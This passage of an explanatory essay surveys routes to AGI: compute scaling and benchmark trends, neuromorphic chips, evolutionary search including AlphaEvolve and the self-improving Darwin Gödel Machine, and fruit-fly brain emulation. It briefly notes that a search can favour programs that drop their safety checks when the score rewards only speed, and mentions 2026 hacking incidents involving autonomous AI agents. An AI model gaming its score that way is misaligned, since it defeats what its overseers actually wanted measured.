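Data centres have grown quickly too. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Atlanta site could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month by December 2025. By November 2026 the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects a Meta site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

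The biggest training runs have not always produced the best models. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known run, but developers publish so little that a larger one could easily be missing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some people suspect it lacked other companies' improvements in method. OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final training run than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says the total including experiments was probably higher, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

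Companies run those experiments to find *algorithmic* improvements, which get more capability from the same amount of computing. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Chips that improve by 49 per cent a year can account for only a small part of that fall.

More recently, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated how Anthropic develops its models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the speed-up, and attributed most of it to help from AI. So this route needs a steady supply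 of ideas for using hardware, as well as enormous amounts of hardware.

### Where the systems stood in late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Capabilities Index with 166 points, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 164, a gap equal to less than two months of progress at the recent rate. Astra was ahead in mathematics and Fable in software engineering. The index is good for comparing models, but no score on it marks human-level ability, so it can't measure how far models are from that level.

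The change has been most dramatic in mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of extremely difficult problems. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best model scored about 5 per cent on the hardest tier when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version with 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish the best systems from one another.

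METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, and estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes and estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

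A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, although the models had not changed.

Some tenfold increases in the horizon are harder to achieve than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people about two to thirty minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI systems. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a much larger one. Some of the steep rise on METR's chart may come from models passing through the two-to-thirty-minute range.

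A 50 per cent success rate is also much lower than most employers would accept. Suppose a model with a 16-hour horizon is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task. It would then succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real failures may not follow that pattern, but someone who gives the model two days' work still cannot expect to get it back finished.

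### Whether scaling is enough

Yann LeCun, who helped to develop convolutional networks, is the best-known critic of the idea that larger language models will lead to AGI. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments, made in talks since 2023, is that errors accumulate, much as they do in Cyc's long chains of reasoning. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing an error that the model never corrects, a 5,000-token answer has less than a 1 per cent chance of being correct (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰).

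Reasoning models can notice a mistake and go back, so they routinely reach correct answers in mathematics after writing thousands of tokens. These results are hard to reconcile with the argument, which assumes that models cannot correct themselves. LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that machines need to learn an internal model of it from video and other sensory data. High scores in mathematics and programming barely test that claim. If he is right, the limitation would matter less for bookkeeping than for engineering work that requires picturing how a machine will jam.

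Sublime's objections concern the design of neural networks in general. A network's inputs and outputs have a fixed format, and changing it basically means restarting the training. He wrongly concluded that it is "absolutely impossible" for an AI to connect to systems it was not supposed to reach. A model that can only produce text can issue commands if someone has connected it to a computer that carries them out, just as a person can write any program using a keyboard's fixed set of keys. The Indian Express article mentions several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026 involving autonomous AI agents.

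He also argued that training requires an *objective function*, a differentiable formula that scores the network's output. Many worthwhile tasks have no such formula. Reinforcement learning can use a score that isn't differentiable, such as pass or fail, because the calculation only needs to adjust the probabilities of the model's own actions. But someone still has to supply the score, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Sublime also claimed that this kind of learning is incompatible with symbolic methods. That does not fit AlphaProof, which learns from proofs that Lean has checked.

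The need for a score remains a serious difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to work that calls for judgement, since it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

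Benchmarks may also overstate what models can do in a real job. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI uses its own models. Between June and October, the length of internal tasks that the models completed with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart. Naam thinks this is because test designers prefer tasks that can be marked pass or fail mechanically, which leaves out much of the mess of ordinary work. The data cover only four months at one company, and task length did still increase. But the internal tasks are closer to most people's jobs than FrontierMath is, and the slower growth on them makes it risky to predict a date for AGI from METR's chart.

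Sublime also listed long-term memory among the requirements for AGI, meaning the ability to remember earlier problems well enough not to repeat mistakes. A model can consult notes from earlier work, but that is different from getting better at a job through practice. Further training can provide that practice, but it risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning something new damages older skills. Shankar and colleagues count lifelong learning without such forgetting among the field's main unsolved problems. Such learning would matter a great deal for a machine that had to learn an unfamiliar profession.

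### Neuromorphic chips

All of these systems run on chips that work very differently from a brain. An ordinary computer keeps its memory apart from its processor and spends much of its time and energy moving data between them, a problem known as the *von Neumann bottleneck*. *Neuromorphic* chips have circuits that imitate neurons, and they store the strength of each connection close to the circuits that use it. An artificial neuron builds up charge as signals arrive. When the charge passes a threshold, the neuron sends a brief pulse, or *spike*, to its neighbours and resets. A neuron that receives no signals does almost no work, so the chip can save a lot of energy when most neurons are quiet.

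Some designs also use *memristors*, components whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. Engineers can arrange them in a grid and store a connection strength in each one. A voltage across a memristor produces a current proportional to the voltage times the stored strength, and currents that meet in the same wire add up. The grid therefore does the basic calculation of a neural network, multiplying inputs by strengths and summing the results, in a single physical step.

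Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, is one of the largest neuromorphic machines. Intel says its 1,152 Loihi 2 chips support up to 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. By Carlsmith's round numbers, that is about 1 per cent of a human brain's neurons and roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of its synapses. The artificial neurons are also much simpler than living ones.

Neuromorphic chips contribute to this route in the same way as any faster or cheaper processor. One of the main obstacles is training a network to run on them, because a spike, like a true-or-false rule, is not differentiable. Engineers can replace the spike with a smooth curve when they calculate the corrections, a technique called a *surrogate gradient*, but the corrections are then approximate.

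Shankar and colleagues list other difficulties, including variation between components, immature programming tools and combining many chips into a larger system. Today's networks are also better suited to ordinary AI processors. Most large language models do huge numbers of multiplications at once and leave few units silent for long, so a chip designed to save energy on silent neurons would save less. To benefit fully, developers would have to redesign and retrain their models for hardware not yet proven capable of training a leading one.

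## Evolutionary search: natural evolution as a bound, and AlphaEvolve

Natural selection produced human brains without a designer, a theory of intelligence or any text to learn from. Moravec took this as a reason to expect machine intelligence. He compared intelligent animals to birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. The philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, and that if evolution can do that, people probably can too, before long.

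Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments. The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution's success as a sign that intelligence can't be extremely hard to create, so engineers will probably manage it by some method. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that engineers could create intelligence by simulating evolution on computers fast enough to do in a few years what natural selection did over hundreds of millions. Only the second argument describes a separate route to AGI, since the first would support every route equally.

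Both arguments assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce, and this is surprisingly difficult to establish.

### Why human existence proves so little

We cannot tell from our own existence how likely evolution is to produce human-level intelligence. Whether it does so on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who wonders about the odds lives on a planet where it succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom call this an *observation selection effect*.

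Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a story in which God tosses a fair coin, then creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes up in a numbered room, and one of them discovers that her room is among the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, she should reason as if she were a random sample from all the people who actually exist. If the coin landed heads, she was certain to be in the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, the chance was only one in a hundred. The probability of heads is therefore

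0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101,

or about 99 per cent. The *Self-Indication Assumption* adds that her own existence is evidence for hypotheses with more people in them. Before she checks her room number, she should consider tails a hundred times as likely as heads. The low room number then cancels this out, and she ends up at 50 per cent.

If the Self-Indication Assumption is right, intelligence is almost certainly not extremely hard to evolve. A universe where it evolves easily contains vastly more observers like us, and this outweighs nearly any evidence on the other side. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that, under this assumption, someone whose evidence favours extreme difficulty by a trillion trillion to one should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the evidence is misleading. But the assumption also makes anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance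 of infinitely many observers like us certain that they exist, which is a good reason not to rest the case for AGI on it.

The Self-Sampling Assumption leads to a more cautious answer. If we compare ourselves with all evolved intelligent beings, every one of them finds that evolution succeeded, so that success alone doesn't favour either hypothesis. Useful evidence has to come from things an intelligent species could easily have failed to find on its planet.

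### Octopuses, crows and lock-picking

*Convergent evolution* is the independent appearance of the same ability in separate lineages. Humans were bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not in octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolving this sort of behaviour from a worm's nervous system was probably not very hard.

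This evidence has two gaps. First, no other living lineage has reached human level, although the first species to get there may prevent others from following by taking over the planet. Second, octopuses, crows and humans all inherited neurons from the same worm, so we can't tell from the number of its clever descendants whether neurons were an enormous stroke of luck. Eyes similarly evolved many times in very different forms, but they all use a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had.

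In slides on the subject, Shulman narrows the explanations for the animal evidence to three. Human-level intelligence may be relatively easy to evolve. There may be a hard step between the intelligence of a crow or chimpanzee and that of a human. Or the common ancestor's brain may have been unusually easy to extend, which observers would not notice because they all descend from such an ancestor.

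The timing of evolution gives some further evidence. Hanson compares it to picking five locks by trial and error within an hour, when some of the locks would normally take ten or a hundred hours. In the attempts that succeed, all the hard locks take about the same time, since each had to fit into the hour. The time left at the end also tends to be about as long as the time each hard lock took.

The Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, and humans arrived about four-fifths of the way through the habitable period. A step is *hard* if it would normally take longer than that whole period. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t grows in proportion to tⁿ, so among planets that complete them before becoming uninhabitable, the share that finish as early as Earth did is about 0.8ⁿ. That share is 21 per cent for seven hard steps, 1 per cent for twenty, and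 two in ten billion for a hundred. Earth's history therefore fits a handful of hard steps much better than hundreds. On the same model, it is very unlikely that more than one occurred in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

But the calculation limits only the number of hard steps. A single step could still be so hard that only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ gets past it. The physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of human evolution to argue that intelligence is rare. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, humans should have appeared earlier, and there is no particular reason why it should typically take about as long as a star lasts. Carter concluded that the typical time is probably much longer than a star's lifetime.

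Shulman and Bostrom think the Self-Sampling Assumption gives the evolutionary argument "perhaps moderate support". That may be enough for AI, because engineers don't need to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells, so it doesn't matter if those steps were nearly impossible. The octopus and crow evidence covers the period after the first nervous systems, which is probably the part most relevant to engineers. Neurons themselves could still be a hidden difficulty, but artificial neurons far simpler than living ones already support language and mathematics. This makes it less likely that living neurons have some essential feature that engineers could never reproduce.

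### The cost of repeating evolution

Repeating evolution would take an enormous computer, even if evolution was not extraordinarily lucky. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computer's size by counting neurons, since testing how well simulated animals think would probably take most of the computation. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. Multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10²⁵. Humans barely affect the total, because there were fewer than ten million of them before farming.

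The cost of simulating one neuron depends on how much detail is necessary. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. A realistic model of the cell's electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million, and dividing the cell into many compartments raises that up to 10,000-fold. On the other hand, a model that treats groups of neurons as single units might need only a thousandth of the simple model's computing. The range is therefore roughly 1 to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than nature:

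10²⁵ neurons × (1 to 10¹⁰) FLOP/s × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s.

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The lower end seems to be a slip, since their own inputs imply a figure a thousand times larger, 10³⁴. They judged that a century of progress in chips at the usual rate would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time could do 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips at around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, or about 10²¹ in total. That is still 10¹³ times too slow for the low end of the corrected range.

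Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate of the total computation instead of the speed. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, wanted to know how much computation it would take to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used evolution as one of six biological reference points, or *anchors*. Animals with neurons have existed for around 600 million years, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumed that the typical animal over that time resembled a nematode, a minute worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOP/s, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at once. Her total was

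10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

This is close to the low end of the corrected 2012 range, since a computer running at 10³⁴ FLOP/s for a year does 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough with 2020 methods, but she gave little weight to evolution as the best guide to the amount needed.

The largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is as much computation as animals performed in 50 seconds of evolution by Cotra's estimate. Repeating all of evolution would take 10⁴¹ FLOP, or 2 × 10¹⁴ times as much. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach that level in about 20 years (5²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴).

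That growth could not last. If costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, a training run that cost $100 million at the start would, after 20 years, cost more than 50,000 times the world's current annual output. If spending stayed the same and chips improved by 49 per cent a year, reaching the same computing power would take over 80 years. So repeating evolution by brute force is not a realistic route to AGI in the next few decades, unless engineers can do it much more efficiently than nature did.

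### Simulated worlds and wasted effort

Some critics think simulating evolution would take far more computation than Cotra estimated, because she counted only neurons. The forum post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that natural selection acts on whole animals in their surroundings, so a simulation would have to include hearts, digestion and weather as well as brains. It suggests allowing one calculation per atom per second, with 10²⁸ atoms in a person, multiplied by 10¹⁰ people and by a million to cover other life and the environment. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, these figures multiply to 10⁶⁰ FLOP, though the post gives 10⁷⁰, and both amounts are far out of reach.

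An energy calculation suggests that these figures greatly overestimate the computation evolution did. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, which collects criticisms of Cotra's estimate, discusses a method that converts the sunlight reaching Earth into an amount of computation. The physical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If all of it had gone into erasing bits with perfect efficiency for 10¹⁶ seconds, it would have erased about 6 × 10⁵³ bits. An estimate of 10⁶⁰ FLOP therefore mostly reflects the inefficiency of simulating the world atom by atom on a computer.

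Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that a copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. Researchers already train programs in abstract settings such as games and theorem-proving. A simulated world that rewarded reasoning directly might work better than one that mostly rewarded quick reactions and good digestion. If a realistic world were necessary, engineers could avoid simulating one by putting the evolving programs into robots, but the robots would have to act in real time, as animals do, so the experiment might take millions of years.

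The study of how embryos develop gives another reason to think the estimate is too low. Erden and Faltings (2025) argue in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* that AI researchers have in effect adopted an older theory of evolution, in which populations adapt through slow statistical change and the growth of each organism hardly matters. In newer accounts, the way organisms are built affects how easily they can adapt. A small genetic change can alter a whole limb while its bones, muscles and nerves still fit together. If evolution relied on this, a simulation that made random changes to separate connections would be less efficient than evolution was.

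The arguments that the estimate is too high seem stronger, because evolution did not select specifically for intelligence. Bigger brains consume energy and take longer to mature, so selection often worked against them. Much of the selection was driven by contests between immune systems and parasites. The same fatal mutations also kept reappearing. Cotra adds that the number of worms depends on how much food and space they have, and is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival also depends heavily on luck, so it is a poor test of ability. An engineer could use smaller populations, tests that depend less on luck, and gradually harder problems.

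The feasibility of this route depends almost entirely on how much all this would reduce the computation required, which nobody can estimate to within a factor of a billion. Shulman and Bostrom say the reduction could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If the starting point is 10⁴¹ FLOP, a reduction of 5 orders would leave the project impossible for a long time, while a reduction of 15 would bring it down to 10²⁶ FLOP, less than companies already use for a single training run.

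Cotra offers one piece of evidence that engineers could need far less computation than evolution did. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, with about 10²³ FLOP. Evolution performed that much computation in a fraction of a second, so if engineers were no more efficient than nature, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. The contrast is even greater for language models. But both learn mainly by adjusting connections to reduce error, so their success is little evidence of how efficient evolutionary algorithms are. Language models also learn from text written by people whose brains had already evolved, so their training didn't have to repeat that evolution.

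### AlphaEvolve

Current evolutionary algorithms search for better computer programs rather than trying to repeat natural history. In the best-known ones, a language model writes the mutations. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced such a system, which combines Gemini language models with programs that automatically score the results.

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies this approach to a problem that suits it. The paper uses OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, to fill grids with as many ones as possible without creating certain forbidden patterns. In the simplest case, no four ones may form the corners of a rectangle. A three-by-three grid can then hold at most six ones, which fill every cell except those on a diagonal. Finding the maximum quickly becomes very difficult as grids get larger, but checking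 a proposed answer is always easy, because a short program can look for rectangles and count the ones.

To use AlphaEvolve, a person supplies instructions, a first program that works at least a little, and a scoring program called an *evaluator*. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve then repeatedly puts a program from its database into a prompt for the language model, which writes a modified version. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it. If the program is correct and scores well enough, AlphaEvolve adds it to the database, where it can become the parent of further versions.

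A search that kept only the highest scorers would soon fill the database with near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve can avoid this by dividing the programs into separate populations. It can also keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. A short program with a mediocre score then survives, and may later prove easier to improve.

The main difference from natural evolution is that a language model chooses the changes instead of making them at random. Changing random characters in a program nearly always breaks it. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the model makes sensible edits, guided by the logic of the parent programs and by advice from the user. The model doesn't learn during the search, because its connection strengths stay fixed. All the progress accumulates in the database.

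Neural networks constantly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The usual method takes 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 grid of smaller matrices and applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49.

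Saving one multiplication in 49 makes a larger difference for bigger matrices, because the method is applied repeatedly and the savings compound. For a matrix with about a million rows (4¹⁰), the new method needs 19 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's, since (48/49)¹⁰ ≈ 0.81. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tried 54 sizes of matrix multiplication. It matched the best known result for 38 of them, improved on it for 14 and fell short on the other two. The language model produced these methods indirectly, by repeatedly rewriting a program that searched for them. It changed, for example, how the program chose its starting points or when it restarted.

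AIwire (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. According to DeepMind, the method had been in use for over a year and recovered about 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. That is a lot of hardware for a company that size, though outsiders can't easily check the figure.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described further uses in physics and electricity grids. Google made the system generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to Nawalgaria, who manages AI products there.

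### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a process similar to AlphaEvolve's to a program that improves itself, rather than to programs that other people want. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for an AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change by experiment.

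The evolved program is a *coding agent*, a language model combined with ordinary software that gives it tools and instructions for approaching a task. The first agent could only run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examines records of its own attempts at programming problems, proposes an improvement and builds it into a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it works and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

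After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its problems from SWE-bench, a test based on real faults in open-source software, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. An experienced engineer might have suggested many of the improvements, such as editing particular lines instead of replacing whole files, and making several attempts at a problem before choosing the best one.

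Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons to find out what had caused the gains. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so the improved agents never helped make further improvements, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, and a single bad change made further progress harder. The archive mattered because two agents on the path to the best one scored lower than their parents, and a simpler search would have discarded them.

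The best of 80 noisy test scores tends to overstate an agent's ability. The best Polyglot agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search, but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench result also comes from a subset of tasks, so the true gain there may be somewhat smaller too. But the gain is probably real. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with a newer one that was not used in the search, the first agent solved 19 per cent of the problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

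Researchers have continued to develop the idea. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the performance of all its descendants. Suppose one agent scores 40 per cent but its descendants never do better, while another scores 30 per cent but has descendants that reach 50. The original system would tend to favour the first agent as a parent, although the second is more promising. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a problem. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) presents another variant, based on "comparative evolution", and *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) lists several new systems in the style of AlphaEvolve, including one for code that runs on graphics chips.

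In 2019 Jeff Clune, one of the senior researchers on the Darwin Gödel Machine, proposed *AI-generating algorithms*, which would produce general AI largely by themselves. They would search for better network designs and learning methods, and invent the environments in which the resulting systems learn. The Darwin Gödel Machine covers only a small part of this. It improves the software around a language model, but the model never changes, and people chose both the benchmark and the rule for selecting parents. In principle, an agent could rewrite the code that trains the model, but Zhang and colleagues left that for later because training is so expensive.

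### Scores and language models

Like reinforcement learning, evolutionary search needs someone to supply a score. It also needs the scoring to be automatic and quick. A search that tests 10,000 candidates, 100 at a time, finishes in about 17 hours if each test takes ten minutes. If each test means waiting five years to see whether a research project succeeds, the search takes 500 years. A person or another language model could give a quick opinion instead, but the search would then favour whatever impresses the judge.

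The search also favors programs that raise their score at the expense of anything the score doesn't measure. If an evaluator rewards only speed, a program that has lost its safety checks may outscore one that still has them. This makes general intelligence a difficult target for evolutionary search, because nobody has an automatic test that covers most cognitive tasks and can't be passed without general intelligence. Natural selection needed no such test because it acted through survival and reproduction, but each trial took an animal's lifetime, and many traits besides intelligence improved an animal's chances.

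The reliance on language models matters more for counting routes to AGI. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the language model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine limits what the system can achieve. The system improved greatly with only 80 new agents, whereas Cotra's calculation assumes 10²¹ worms at a time. The main reason for the difference is that a language model already contains a great deal of information about which changes to a program are likely to help. AlphaEvolve and its relatives, like AlphaProof, would therefore be poor insurance against the failure of neural networks. An evolutionary route that didn't depend on language models would need another way to avoid most of the wasted effort in natural evolution.

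## Brain emulation: the fruit fly

Whole brain emulation would copy an existing brain instead of repeating the process that produced brains, as evolutionary search would. After a workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom turned the idea into a research plan in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Their plan has the same three steps as Bostrom's later outline: scan a preserved brain, translate the images into a model, and run the model on a computer. The computer would also have to simulate a body and perhaps its surroundings.

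Sandberg and Bostrom think this requires little understanding of the brain as a whole. A programmer can make an old console's games run on a laptop by reproducing what the console's processor does with each instruction, without knowing how the games work. The programmer can also ignore the electric currents inside the console's chips, because only the ones and zeros affect the game. The main unknown in brain emulation is which of the brain's small-scale processes, if any, neuroscientists can ignore in the same way.

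### How much detail is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail. Near the top, a model represents whole brain regions and the links between them. At level 4, each neuron is a unit that fires when it receives enough input. Level 5 adds the cell membrane's electrical properties, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. The levels below these include proteins, then single molecules, then quantum effects.

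The plan depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call *scale separation*: large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the fine details of what happens below it. Programmers can ignore the currents in a computer because computers have this property. Turbulent water lacks it, since tiny swirls can change the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains have no scale separation at any level.

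More detailed levels require less theory but more scanning and computing. A model of brain regions needs little computing but a deep theory of what each region does, while a model of molecules needs an impossible amount of scanning and computing. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough, though two suspected that early emulations would need some elements from levels 8 or 9. Seventeen years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still described the necessary level of detail as a central unresolved question.

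The amount of detail needed also depends on the goal. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that has the full range of human behaviour and learning ability from one that also reproduces a particular person's memories and skills. The first would be enough for AGI.

### Mapping one fly's brain

The adult fruit fly is the best case for judging how far the plan has come, because researchers have scanned its whole brain, mapped the wiring from the scan and run a model based on the map. Its brain is only about 0.04 cubic millimetres, but flies can navigate, court, fight and form long-term memories. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) presented the FlyWire project's map.

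The map shows the brain of one seven-day-old female. In 2018 a different team published images of this brain, made by cutting it into extremely thin slices and photographing them with an electron microscope. FlyWire's software aligned the images and traced each neuron from slice to slice. Tracing software sometimes loses a thin branch or joins two neurons, so people had to check the results. Other programs located the synapses and predicted which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, since the images don't show this directly.

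Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading took 33 person-years. The 2018 team had spent an average of 11.2 hours tracing each of its first 120 neurons. At that rate, the whole brain would have taken about 780 person-years.

The finished map of the fruit fly (*Drosophila*) brain contains 139,255 neurons and 2,701,601 connections, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. The brain has more than 50 million synapses, and two neurons count as connected only if there are enough synapses between them to pass a threshold. The threshold matters because the software makes mistakes. *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology* reports the developers' claim that about 95 per cent of connections are correct if researchers ignore those with fewer than five synapses. This filter removes many false connections, but probably some real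 weak ones too.

### Running the map

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, ran a simple model on an earlier version of the map with about 127,400 neurons. Every neuron in the model follows the same rules. Its voltage v rests at −52 millivolts. Whenever a neighbour fires, each synapse from that neighbour adds 0.275 millivolts to the neuron's input g, or subtracts it if the neighbour is inhibitory. The voltage and the input then change according to

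dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20 and dg/dt = −g / 5,

with time in milliseconds. The first equation moves the voltage towards a level that depends on the input, and back to −52 when the input stops. The second makes the input fade within a few milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45, the neuron fires and resets.

In these equations, one signal through one synapse raises the voltage by at most 0.04 millivolts, so about 160 synapses would have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire. But if a neighbour fires 100 times a second, about 50 synapses from it are enough, because the input builds up faster than it fades.

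Shiu and colleagues took almost all of the numbers from earlier research and from the map. The only one they adjusted was the 0.275 millivolts that sets the strength of every synapse in the brain. They based it on a known feeding reflex. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, a motor neuron called MN9 helps it extend its *proboscis*, the tube it eats with. They picked the value that made MN9 fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second.

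They had tuned the model on this reflex, so checking that sugar activated MN9 was a weak test. For a better test, they shuffled the connection strengths at random. MN9 responded to sugar in every simulation with the real strengths, but in only one of 100 with shuffled strengths.

They also tested predictions that had played no part in tuning the model. Earlier work suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, attracted flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would make flies less likely to extend the proboscis, but would not stop them if the sugar was strong enough. Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons in living flies with light, a technique called *optogenetics*, and found that both predictions were correct.

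The second behaviour was grooming. Flies clean their antennae when certain touch-sensitive neurons fire. Two groups of these neurons connect to the same cell in the grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, and recordings from living flies showed the same result. Someone reading the map might have expected both groups to activate it, but in the model three inhibitory neurons cancelled the effect of the second group.

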